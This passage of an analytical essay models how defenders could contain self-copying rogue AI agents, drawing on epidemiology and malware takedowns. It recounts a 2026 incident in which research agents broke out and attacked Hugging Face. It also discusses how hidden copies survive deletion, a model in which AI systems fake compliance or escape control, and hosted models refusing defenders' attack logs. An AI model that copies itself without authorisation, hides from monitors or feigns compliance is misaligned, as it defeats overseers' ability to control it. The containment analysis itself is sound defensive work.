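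Fraser and colleagues argue that health officials can estimate R0 and θ from the first few hundred cases. If the records survive, defenders could more simply count how many copies each deleted copy had made. The average gives an estimate of R without their having to know b or L. In a growing population this estimate would be too low, because the copies that defenders find first are disproportionately those with short lags.

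### Tracing a copy's descendants

In contact tracing, epidemiologists follow a known case to the people that person may have infected. This is efficient because undetected infections are most likely to be among the contacts of known cases. According to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, tracing and quarantine succeeded against smallpox and SARS but not against the British foot-and-mouth epidemic. Defenders could similarly trace AI copies by reading a found copy's records to see where it set up others.

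Tracing the copies made by a detected copy shortens the lag for the next generation. When defenders find a copy that is L days old, the copies it made are L/2 days old on average. With a lag of eight days and 0.2 copies per day, R is 1.6 without tracing. If defenders reach the next generation one day after finding the parent, those copies last about 4.9 days on average, and their R is just under 1.

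Defenders can then trace that generation's copies, and so on, while the youngest copies keep making new ones. Let t be the time that each step takes. Assume that the trail never goes cold, that defenders can follow every branch at once, and that they find all later copies only by tracing. The total number of copies ever made, including the first, is then on average

e^(xL), where x is the smaller solution of x = be^(tx)

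This equation has a solution only if bt is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. At 0.2 copies per day, each step must take less than about 1.8 days. If tracing is slower, new copies can appear faster than defenders trace them, and the population can grow without limit.

| Time per tracing step | Total copies, first found after 10 days | Total copies, first found after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instant | 7 | 400 |
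| Half a day | 9 | 820 |
| One day | 13 | 2,400 |
| A day and a half | 26 | 18,000 |
| Two days | no limit | no limit |

In this idealised model, a late first discovery makes the outbreak much larger, but it doesn't affect whether tracing can succeed. Fast tracing still ends the outbreak, so discovery after 30 days with one-day tracing steps is better in the long run than discovery after ten days with two-day steps.

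The same calculation gives time limits for the copying rates discussed so far.

| Population | Longest lag if defenders find every copy separately | Longest tracing step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent making 0.2 copies per day | 5 days | 1.8 days |
| Agent gaining one television box every one to two days, one box per copy | 1–2 days | 9–18 hours |
| Agents in Palisade's simulator | 1.3 hours | 28 minutes |
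| Code Red in the simulations by Moore and colleagues | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |

Human investigators could plausibly meet the limits in the first row and perhaps the second. Meeting the other two would require automatic tracing as well as automatic detection.

Contact tracing can help even when it misses some contacts. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* models bird flu with an R0 of 1.1, where 40 per cent of infections cause no symptoms and officials trace 40 per cent of contacts. In that model, tracing and self-isolation cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than ten. Faster-spreading infections are harder to control this way. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviews a COVID-19 model in which tracing and isolation stopped outbreaks with an R0 above 2.5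 when less than 1 per cent of transmission occurred before symptoms.

Tracing also depends on finding the parent first, so it doesn't help when nobody ever finds any member of a family of copies. Fraser and colleagues found that their equations overestimated the effect of tracing, sometimes substantially, when isolation was imperfect. The equations treated isolation and tracing as independent, but officials trace the contacts only of people they have isolated.

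If defenders wipe a machine immediately, they may destroy the records that show where the AI's copies went. They can avoid most of this problem by cutting off the machine's network access and saving its storage before deletion.

### Lags in the July 2026 attack

The attack on Hugging Face shows how long organisations took to deal with unauthorised agents. These agents were not a self-copying population, so the lags are only proxies for L. The lags also cover a whole incident, in which many agents came and went, rather than the lifetime of a single agent.

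OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and removed the attacker's access, but it did not yet know which model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, its staff found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and OpenAI stopped the tests. It reported that all work with that family of research models had ended by 23 July, but then found one more version running, which it shut down on 29 July.

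The table shows what R would be if a copy made 0.2 copies per day and survived for each of these periods.

| Period | Length | What it measures | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to last action against Hugging Face | 4.5 days | How long the agents were active against their target | 0.9 |
| 11 to 20 July | 9 days | How long it took to find out where the agents came from | 1.8 |
| 11 to 29 July | 18 days | How long it took to shut down the last version of the model | 3.6 |
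| 27 June to 20 July | 23 days | Time from an early OpenAI alert to containment | 4.6 |

The 4.5 days come from Hugging Face's later timeline of 17,600 actions, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and may include preparations before the break-in. Only this lag would have kept the population below the threshold. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines without knowing where they came from, but the source kept running until OpenAI identified it. Similarly, removing self-copying agents from one company's machines would leave copies elsewhere running.

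Hugging Face's investigators used AI to analyse the attacker's log, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried hosted models, which refused to process the log because it was full of real attack commands, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident, which would avoid this delay.

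At OpenAI, the longest delay came after people had noticed unauthorised activity. In late May, about eight weeks before containment, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' access. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. More alerts alone would therefore not have shortened this lag much, because staff had to recognise what the alerts meant.

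OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A total lag of one hour would give an R of about 0.8 even at the speed of Palisade's simulator. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this one.

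Lags for real self-copying agents would probably be longer than those in July. The July agents made thousands of conspicuous attempts against a company with its own security staff, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare records. Attribution was easier still in another 2026 episode, described in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. A copy running quietly on a rented server would leave fewer such clues, and OpenAI's one-hour goal would not apply to it, because OpenAI monitors only the agents it runs itself. The lag would depend on the hosting company or the machine's owner.

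## Incomplete removal and copies that are never found

If a copy runs on a machine that nobody ever checks, its detection lag never ends. The limits on L in the previous section hold only if defenders find every copy. A more realistic model also needs a coverage parameter c, the share of copies that defenders ever find and remove.

Suppose defenders find this share L days after each copy starts. The other copies, the hidden ones, disappear only through background losses, such as a rented account running out of money, at a rate of e per day. A hidden copy then lasts 1/e days on average. A findable copy lasts (1 − exp(−eL))/e days, slightly less than L, because background losses remove a few copies before defenders do. (Here exp is the exponential function, since the letter e stands for the loss rate.) Multiplying these lifetimes by the copying rate gives

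R = cb(1 − exp(−eL))/e + (1 − c)b/e

Suppose each copy makes 0.1 new copies per day, defenders delete the copies they can find after five days, and 1 per cent of copies are lost each day to other causes. On average, a findable copy then makes 0.49 new copies and a hidden one makes ten. If defenders could find every copy, R would be 0.49 and the population would collapse. If they can find 90 per cent, R is 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.44, and the population grows.

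The number of copies in this example doubles only about every three months, and defenders could easily misread this slow growth. Only one new copy in ten is hidden, but hidden copies last so long that they make up about 57 per cent of those running at any time, and therefore produce about the same share of new copies. Copying is uneven, as the spread of behaviour between agents was. Defenders who counted the offspring of the copies they deleted would get an average of 0.49 and conclude that the population was shrinking.

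The table shows how different improvements change R in this example.

| Change | R |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.44 |
| Halve the lag to 2.5 days | 1.22 |
| Delete findable copies immediately | 1.00 |
| Raise coverage from 90 to 95 per cent | 0.96 |
| Double the background loss to 2 per cent per day | 0.93 |

Speed can't make up for low coverage. Even if defenders delete findable copies the moment they start, hidden copies still contribute (1 − c)b/e, so coverage has to be above 1 − e/b, which is 90 per cent here. With a five-day lag, it has to be about 95 per cent. The last row matters because background losses also affect copies that nobody finds. For example, if hosting companies made every customer confirm their identity every month, some hidden copies would lose their hosts without anyone identifying them as AI agents.

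Copies can also be missed because nobody thinks they exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down. These agents use resources and take actions that others can still trace to that organisation. When agents operate across many organisations, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

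Coverage, the share of copies that defenders find, is hard to measure because defenders don't know how many they missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals, and they estimate the total by comparing two independent searches. If one search finds 80 copies, another finds 60, and 48 are in both, the second search found 60 per cent of the copies found by the first. If it also found 60 per cent of all copies, there are about 100 in total. But if another 20 copies are invisible to both searches, the estimate is still 100 when the true total is 120. The method works only if copies that are hard to find in one search aren't also hard to find in the other.

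### Hidden by chance or by inheritance

The formula for R assumes that every new copy has the same chance of being hidden, whichever copy made it. That would be roughly true if hiding depended on luck, such as whether a host's owner happens to check it. The outcome is very different if copies inherit their parents' ability to hide.

Suppose each copy makes only copies of its own kind, hidden or findable, so the two groups grow or shrink separately. With the same numbers as before, findable copies have an R of 0.49 and die out, while hidden copies have an R of 10 and double every 7.7 days. If there are 90 findable and 10 hidden copies at the start, almost no findable ones are left after 30 days, but there are about 150 hidden ones. After 60 days there are about 2,200. Coverage starts at 90 per cent and falls towards zero, even though the defenders haven't become any worse at their work. Deleting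 the findable copies faster doesn't slow the growth of the hidden ones.

This can happen even if inheritance is unreliable. A hidden copy makes ten copies in its lifetime, so the hidden line grows as long as more than one in ten of them is also hidden. If half are hidden, each hidden copy leaves five hidden successors.

Whether real agents would inherit hiding is an open question, but they can clearly inherit other things their parents have learned. The agents described on *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the university research group Bau Lab, install tools, fix bugs and document what they learn. A copy that starts from its parent's text files starts with that knowledge. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* compares the notes that agents passed on in Anthropic's device study to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during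 their lives. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN makes the same point in its summary of a 2026 paper on evolvable AI, adding that such systems could improve by design instead of relying on random mutations.

Some copies could inherit their parent's low chance of detection without any agent learning to hide. A copy on a poorly monitored network may find it easiest to set up its next copy there, and its descendants would then be hidden because of where they run. Defenders could expose the whole line by starting to monitor that network.

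### How deletion selects for copies that are hard to find

When hiding is inherited, deletion increases the share of copies that are hidden. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and only one is hidden. After 20 days of deletion, about a dozen copies are left, and about half of these are hidden. Defenders might well declare success then, but by day 77 there are 1,000 copies again, on average, and practically all of them are hidden.

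*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as evolutionary pressure, in which copies that are better at evading detection replace the others. This is correct only if copies inherit that advantage. If every copy has the same chance of being hidden regardless of its parent, the copies that survive deletion are mostly hidden for a while, but their offspring are as easy to find as before.

The usual comparison is drug resistance. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones, which then multiply. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues by analogy that weak exposure to human defences is dangerous, because antibiotic doses too low to stop susceptible bacteria still select for resistant ones. Bacteria can also pass resistance to other bacteria, sometimes of a different species, on small rings of DNA. Agents could do something similar by sharing notes, which could let findable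 copies become hidden without having a hidden parent.

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argued that the worst response to self-copying agents would be to reduce their numbers without eliminating them, so defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every copy in its niche. The essay's author agreed where evolution is already under way, but thought incomplete removal would matter less if there were only a handful of replicators that weren't changing much.

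The commenter's advice seems too strong as a general rule. In the example above, there are about 1,000 hidden copies on day 77 whether or not anyone deletes the others. Without deletion there would be about a million copies in total. Partial removal therefore prevents a lot of copying without helping the hidden copies spread. It backfires if copies compete for a limited supply of hosts or money, because deleting the findable copies then leaves more for the hidden ones. The commenter assumed such competition, since he expected self-copying agents to fill every niche quickly. Partial removal could also backfire if agents learn from failed attempts to delete them.

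Fast deletion also makes a hidden line less likely to appear. Suppose 100 findable copies are running, and one new copy in 1,000 acquires a way of hiding that it passes on. With a lag of five days, the 100 copies and their descendants make about 95 more before they die out, and the chance of a lasting hidden line is about 8 per cent. With a lag of nine days, R is still below 1, at 0.86, but the population makes about 620 more copies and the chance rises above 40 per cent. It is therefore worth pushing R well below 1 instead of just under it.

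Hiding probably slows replication, because a copy that avoids attention may have to work more slowly or pass up good hosts. But hidden copies could keep spreading even if hiding slowed them a lot. One that replicated at a fifth of the normal rate would still have an R of 2 in this example.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model these costs for AI systems that humans can penalise by restricting their replication. They compare four inherited types. Self-directed systems openly put their own replication first, and compliant systems do useful work for humans. The third type only appears compliant, and the fourth replicates outside the channels that humans control. In their example, compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent, and escaping control by 20 per cent. Humans misjudge a self-directed or compliant system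 10 per cent of the time. The table gives each type's growth relative to a system with no costs or penalties.

| Share of new copies the penalty blocks | Self-directed | Compliant | Fakes compliance | Escapes control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Open self-direction is the most successful type under a weak penalty, real compliance under a moderate one, and faked compliance under a harsh one, because humans sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake but never punish the fakers. Real compliance does best only if the penalty blocks between about 12 and 56 per cent of new copies. By Lo and Zhao's formula, if humans misjudged 5 per cent of systems instead of 10, real compliance would do best even if systems judged self-directed were completely banned from copying. More accurate detection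 would therefore help more than harsher punishment. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, and the model doesn't fit a population in which every copy is unauthorised, because such copies cannot switch to compliance. It is more relevant to agents that companies run legally.

*Interactive Alignment* also notes that the bacterial comparison is limited because AI agents can reason about the future. Bacteria become resistant only through variants that happen to survive the drug, whereas an agent might expect deletion and prepare for it before any copy is deleted. Defenders can prepare too, as medical researchers sometimes do by exposing microbes to controlled doses of an antibiotic to learn how resistance is likely to evolve. For risky experiments that put AI agents under similar selection, *Interactive Alignment* suggests registration with an independent body, with stricter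 containment and reporting as the agents' capabilities grow.

### When new copies keep arriving

Good coverage can also fail to shrink a population if permitted agents keep producing unauthorised copies. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, models a growing permitted population that occasionally creates unauthorised copies, which monitoring removes before they can replace themselves. Every unauthorised line eventually dies out, but the expected number of unauthorised copies still grows without limit, at the same rate as the permitted population.

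Suppose the number of permitted agents grows by 10 per cent per generation, and each has a 1 per cent chance per generation of producing an unauthorised copy. If R among the unauthorised copies is 0.5, their population settles at about 1.7 per cent of the permitted population. That is about 17 copies when there are 1,000 permitted agents and about 1,700 when there are 100,000.

Once R is well below 1, preventing new arrivals helps more than deleting copies faster. Halving R from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the unauthorised population by 29 per cent, while halving the number of new arrivals reduces it by 50 per cent. Cadotte notes that a pathogen that spreads poorly among humans can still adapt if it keeps arriving from another host. Similarly, each new unauthorised copy could start a hidden line.

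### Periodic sweeps

Defenders may search in occasional campaigns instead of continuously, for example by checking all their servers once a month. Between two sweeps that are T days apart, the population multiplies by exp(bT), where b is the copying rate after subtracting background losses. If each sweep removes a share f of the copies, the population shrinks only if (1 − f)exp(bT) is below 1, which means

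f > 1 − exp(−bT)

The table applies this to a population that doubles every week.

| Time between sweeps | Share each sweep has to remove |
| --- | --- |
| 1 day | 9% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 95% |
| 90 days | 99.99% |

Zhang and colleagues apply another form of this rule to cleaning infected OpenClaw agents, where one cycle is the time between sweeps.

A single sweep that misses some copies only delays their growth. Removing 99 per cent of the copies reduces the population a hundredfold, which 6.6 doublings reverse in about 46 days if the population doubles weekly. According to Digital Trends, Anthropic expects self-replicating models on household devices to double in roughly a day at first. At that rate they would recover in less than a week, and a weekly sweep would have to remove more than 99 per cent of them to stop them from increasing.

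Repeated sweeps work much better if each one misses different copies. Two sweeps in quick succession that each find 80 per cent of the copies present remove 96 per cent in total if their misses are independent. If the same fifth of copies escapes both, the total stays at 80 per cent. If copies inherit the ability to hide, each later sweep removes a smaller share. Defenders should therefore vary their search methods rather than repeat the one that worked best last time.

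Changing which copies they target can backfire on defenders, though. Cadotte gives an example of two sets of rules that would each wipe out a population if applied all the time, but that make it double every generation when defenders alternate between them. Suppose copies run on rented servers and on household devices. When defenders concentrate on the devices, copies there die without successors, but each copy on a server sets up two new copies on devices before it disappears. When defenders concentrate on the servers, the opposite happens. If defenders stick to either target, the copies all end up there and die out. If they switch every generation, the copies are always in the place defenders have just stopped attacking, so their number keeps doubling. Real agents wouldn't move in such perfect alternation, but the example is a good reason to sweep both places at once.

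Sweeps may also provoke copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of self-replication in which an automated process periodically shuts down some deployed services to reclaim resources. If agents responded to such losses by copying themselves, sweeps would have to be more thorough. In the example with weekly doubling and monthly sweeps, if every survivor made one extra copy right after each sweep, the share of copies that each sweep must remove would rise from 95 to about 97.4 per cent.

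### Cutting off what copies share

Defenders can remove many copies without finding each one by closing a service that those copies all depend on. Agents that rent access to a hosted model are the clearest case, because the company that runs the model can stop answering their requests. The copies' files may still exist, but the copies can't do anything without a model.

Lo and Zhao build their model around such shared failures because systems of the same lineage often share weights, training infrastructure and computing power. In their model, such a failure eliminates an AI population that can neither restore itself nor get help from humans, but a population that can restore itself survives. Unauthorised agents can't count on a human to restart them, so their survival depends on finding a new model or host by themselves.

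A model provider can switch a model off for everyone or close only the accounts of rogue agents. Switching it off is certain to reach all the agents that rent it, but it also cuts off every legitimate customer. Closing accounts spares the other customers, but the provider first has to identify the rogue accounts, so removal again depends on what share of them it finds. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports a government demand that falls between the two: in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A government may therefore demand a broad cut-off at short notice, but nationality is much easier to check than whether an account belongs to a self-copying agent.

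A cut-off doesn't reach agents that run their own weights. Suppose 99 per cent of copies rent a model from one provider and 1 per cent run an open-weight model. A cut-off by the provider is then a 99 per cent sweep that works only once, because the remaining copies and their descendants don't need the provider. A cut-off also favours agents that have already arranged a second provider. Air and colleagues write that once agents have left the infrastructure they started on, there is "no single off switch". Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that Anthropic makes the same point about models that spread across household devices.

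Agents with their own weights can still depend on the same host, security weakness or wallet. The Bau Lab agents all ran on servers from one hosting company, which could have stopped them all. Copies that get into machines through the same weakness lose access to new hosts when owners fix it, and copies that spend from the same wallet all run out of money when someone empties it. Agents depend on these less completely than on a hosted model, because they can replace a host or a source of money piece by piece.

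In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware and arrested people involved. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, Emotet was spreading again within a year. It had human operators who could rebuild it, so the case is only a rough guide to agents that copy themselves. But it does show that the effects of a successful coordinated operation against shared infrastructure can be temporary.

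### The debate over personality self-replicators

The effect of cutting off a provider is central to the argument over *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay. The essay lists ways to shut down agents that copy only their text files. Hosting companies can close their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, and financial firms can block their money. Defenders may also find a security flaw in the software that runs the agents.

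None of these measures is complete by itself. Hosting companies can easily act against a visible agent on an ordinary server, but not against one on a decentralised system that no company controls. Credit cards are simple to block, but according to the essay, it is uncertain how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token that agents use. One commenter replied that tokens are traceable by design, so agents would leave a trail that makes them easier to study and cut off from money. The essay predicts that shutdown will range from simple to very difficult, and will be hardest for agents that combine decentralised hosting with an open-weight model.

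Another commenter on the essay was more worried. He argued that model providers can't stop an agent that can move between them or fall back on an open-weight model on its own machine. If such agents also evolved, he said, a coordinated shutdown would become very hard once the population was diverse enough. The essay's author replied that only a few companies then offered models good enough to run such agents for long periods, which gave those companies "a very powerful point of intervention". He agreed that intervention would be much harder with a diverse population, but he wasn't convinced that one would develop, because many evolutionary lineages go extinct. He put the chance that the problem would cause serious harm during 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start.

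Both sides accept that providers have a lot of power early on and less later. They differ mainly on how quickly this will change. The author's case depended on open-weight models being bad at long tasks, a premise that has weakened since March. Open-weight models have since spread from machine to machine in Palisade's and Anthropic's tests. Both tests used easy targets, so they don't show that open-weight agents could survive outside a laboratory. But the results make it risky to assume that only a few companies can supply a capable model.

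Some evidence also suggests that an agent's identity can survive a change of model. In *Persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to support an "awakened" persona taken from online communities. The persona then directed its own copying onto an unmodified GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. It persisted in both, and the original had a hard time telling the new version from itself. This partly supports the commenter's claim that agents could switch models, but a persona that sounds the same on a weaker model may no longer be able to rent a server or set up a copy. The agent would also have to switch before the provider cut it off.

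Providers would have trouble recognising the agents. A commenter suggested that the agents' traffic would reveal them, but the essay's author answered that providers together process tens of trillions of tokens per day and that successful agents would try to blend in. Another commenter pointed out that defenders can't inspect the agents' files and have to judge from behaviour, such as creating new servers and accounts, which plenty of ordinary software also does. An optimistic commenter expected many clumsy failures before any agent succeeded, which would let defenders learn. The same commenter thought that early agents might rely too heavily on one route and so be easy to shut down.

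The essay recommends that hosting companies, model providers and financial firms prepare before such agents appear. Hosting companies would plan how to detect servers that make frequent requests to models, providers would work out how to recognise and block the agents' requests, and financial firms would decide when to demand stricter identity checks. Together they would also miss fewer copies. If each independently missed 30 per cent, only about 3 per cent would escape all three. However, an agent that runs its own weights on a stolen machine does not need a hosting company, a model provider or a financial firm.

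## Reservoirs: stored and surviving copies that restart spread

Deleting every running copy doesn't end the spread if someone can start another from a stored file. Epidemiologists call the source of a returning infection a reservoir, which *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (Haydon et al., 2002) defines as one or more connected populations or environments in which a pathogen can persist permanently and from which it reaches a target population. The target is the population somebody wants to protect. If that is a company's servers, the reservoir might be stored files on an employee's laptop, copies running on another firm's network, or both.

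Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, defines a reservoir without reference to a target, as any ecological system where the infectious agent survives indefinitely. The two definitions differ on cases like the spotted hyenas of the Serengeti, which seem to carry their own strain of rabies without falling ill or infecting other species. Haydon and colleagues don't count these hyenas as a reservoir unless the strain causes disease in another species. The AI equivalent is an archived agent on a disk that nobody connects to anything. Haydon and colleagues' definition seems more useful to defenders, because it directs attention to the files that somebody might start.

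One test for an outside reservoir is to cut the target population off from everything outside it. If the infection then dies out, it had been coming from a reservoir. A company could disconnect an infected network and see whether the copies disappear and then return after reconnection. If they persist during isolation, either the company's own machines are sustaining them or a stored copy inside the network is restarting them.

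Guessing at the reservoir can waste a lot of effort. In the 1950s, researchers found the parasite that causes Rhodesian sleeping sickness in a single bushbuck. Officials assumed wildlife was the main reservoir and culled it widely. Researchers did not identify cattle as reservoir hosts until 1966. Control programmes now concentrate on treating cattle.

### Control, elimination and eradication

*Towards the endgame and beyond* defines three distinct public health goals. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and continuing the measures that keep it there. Elimination means no new infections in a defined area, perhaps with continued work to stop the disease from returning. Eradication means a permanent worldwide reduction to zero with no more risk of reintroduction. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) quotes the definition behind the 1980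 announcement that smallpox was gone, which adds that countermeasures are no longer needed.

For AI agents, control would mean few running copies, and elimination would mean none on a particular network or in a particular country. Eradication would mean no running copies anywhere and no copies left that could restart the spread. Control and elimination are possible while stored copies remain, but eradication is not.

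A small model shows the difference. Let D be the number of stored copies, and let a be the chance per day that somebody or something starts any one of them. Running copies copy themselves and disappear at rates b and d as before, so their number N changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d)N + aD

If b is below d, the population no longer shrinks to zero. It settles where losses balance additions, at

N = aD/(d − b)

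Suppose b is 0.08 and d is 0.10, so R is 0.8 and the running copies would die out on their own. If there are 100 stored copies and each has a 0.001 chance per day of being started, a new one starts every ten days on average. The number of running copies then settles at 0.1/(0.10 − 0.08) = 5. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a person who launches one agent a day, except that the new agents come from stored files.

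The number of running copies would vary by chance around the average of five, and about 13 per cent of the time it would be zero. Defenders who checked at such a moment might think they had finished. Doubling the removal rate to 0.2 would cut the average to 0.8, but the average would reach zero only if defenders got rid of the stored copies or stopped anyone from starting them.

An observer might again mistake this steady number for a self-sustaining population. Defenders could find R by checking where each new copy came from, because when the number is steady, R equals the share of new copies that running copies set up. Here running copies make 0.4 new copies per day and the stock supplies 0.1, so the share is four in five and R is 0.8.

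### When running copies add to the stock

The stock need not stay at 100, because a running agent could also store copies. Let each running copy store s new ones per day, and let defenders delete stored copies at a rate of w per day. A running copy lasts 1/d days, so it stores s/d copies in its lifetime. If a stored copy runs at most once, the chance that it starts before defenders delete it is a/(a + w). Adding the two ways of leaving successors gives

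R = b/d + (s/d) × a/(a + w)

With s at 0.03, each running copy stores 0.3 copies on average. If nobody deletes the stored copies, they all eventually start, and R rises from 0.8 to 1.1. If defenders delete stored copies at the same rate as they start, half never run and R is 0.95.

The formula fits an agent that saves itself to disk, shuts down and later resumes. It underestimates spread from ordinary files, which remain on the disk after someone starts a copy from them. Such a file produces a/w running copies on average before its deletion, so the fraction a/(a + w) in the formula becomes a/w.

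| How fast defenders delete stored copies | R if each starts at most once | R if each can start repeatedly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.10 | no limit |
| Half as fast as others start them | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| As fast as others start them | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| One and a half times as fast | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Four times as fast | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a starting rate of 0.001 per day, deleting stored files one and a half times as fast would give defenders nearly two years on average to delete each file, so finding all the files matters much more than deleting them quickly. If defenders delete nine-tenths of the files immediately but never find the rest, each file they miss can go on producing running copies forever. R then has no limit, and the population eventually grows however quickly defenders delete the running copies.

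"Eventually" could be a very long time, though. With these numbers, the population would double about every 13 years, and no set of rates would hold for that long. Even in the first column, where R is 1.1 without deletion, the doubling time is about four years if stored copies wait 1,000 days on average. With the same R, it falls to about three months if they wait ten days. A reservoir of rarely used files therefore hinders eradication more than control.

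### Who or what starts a stored copy

The value of a depends on what does the starting, and there are at least three possibilities.

A person might restart a stored copy out of curiosity, for profit, or by accident when restoring a server from an unchecked backup. Deleting running copies doesn't affect how often this happens, except perhaps by drawing attention to the agent. Laws and prosecutions might affect it more.

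A scheduled program could restart a copy without anyone deciding to. Many servers automatically restart a service that has stopped, so a copy that staff shut down might be running again after the next reboot. These restarts are frequent but predictable, and defenders can find them by inspecting the machine. Copies set to start on the same date would be harder to deal with because they would all appear at once. At R = 0.8, a hundred copies would still decline in number, but they might overwhelm staff used to handling five.

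The third possibility is that another agent starts a stored copy. If only running copies of the same agent can do this, restarts are part of the copying rate, and defenders need just one moment with no running copies anywhere to end the spread. But an unrelated agent could still start a stored copy, for example if its owner asked it to restore a folder of old projects.

Stored copies can also become useless without anyone deleting them, which adds to w. An agent that consists of text files and uses a hosted model needs a working account and a model that the provider still offers. An agent stored with its own weights can remain usable much longer if somebody still has suitable hardware.

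### Conficker and Emotet

No one has measured a reservoir of AI copies, but two clean-ups of conventional malware show how infections survive a successful operation against them.

Conficker was a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Infected machines looked for instructions at a new list of internet addresses every day. Early in 2009 an industry group took control of those addresses, so the machines contacted the group instead of the attackers. The group made small errors twice that March, and both times the attackers regained part of the botnet and updated it. The attackers then largely abandoned it, which made Conficker a rare chance to observe removal that no one was resisting.

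Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the defenders' logs to follow the infection in 62 countries until September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. The researchers found that these centres had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of the infection. They suggest that providers may have ignored the notices because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers told them that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after their machines were cleaned.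 In many countries the infection declined more slowly than the use of vulnerable Windows versions, so infected users were less likely than average to replace their computers.

If AI copies disappeared as slowly as Conficker did, each copy would need to make only one new copy every two years to keep the population from shrinking. This is probably too pessimistic for a dangerous agent, since owners had little reason to remove a neutralised worm, but it seems a better guide to forgotten copies that cause no trouble. Neglected machines can also be open to later infections. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs, although a day-by-day comparison gave only 6 per cent.

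Asghari and colleagues tried epidemic models but abandoned them. Basic models assume constant rates, which is unrealistic over six years, and the SIR model doesn't allow reinfection. In some countries, different combinations of infection and recovery rates also fitted the data equally well. Anyone trying to estimate b and d from a declining count of AI copies would face the same problem.

Emotet returned much faster. When police took over its several hundred servers in January 2021, they redirected infected machines to their own servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). On 25 April, they used this access to uninstall the malware from almost every infected machine at once. In mid-November, Emotet reappeared on machines already infected with another botnet, TrickBot, whose operators were helping to rebuild Emotet, according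 to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

In the terms of Haydon and colleagues, the TrickBot machines were a source population, meaning one that passes the infection directly to the target. The infection had survived with Emotet's operators, who still had the software and were willing to use it. TrickBot had also survived an operation against it. It lost 94 per cent of its core servers in October 2020 but infected more than 140,000 victims in the following year, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), of the security firm Check Point.

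How far Emotet recovered depends on the measure. Ladutska and colleagues estimated that within weeks its activity was at least half the January level. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) reports about 130,000 infected machines by March 2022, or 8 per cent of the 1.6 million before the takedown. Either way, ten months with hardly any running infections had not made the next outbreak much harder to start. Deleting the running copies of an AI agent would similarly have little lasting effect if the people who launched it kept their files and still had a reason to launch it again.

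### Smallpox and Guinea worm

*Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* recounts that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and that campaigns against malaria, hookworm and yellow fever failed. *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research* lists what made smallpox different. The vaccine gave lifelong immunity, the symptoms were easy to see, and no animal carried the virus. Once the last chain of human infections ended, no source remained in nature that could restart spread. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep stored copies of the virus, but these are few and guarded, and the chance that anyone starts an outbreak from them is very low.

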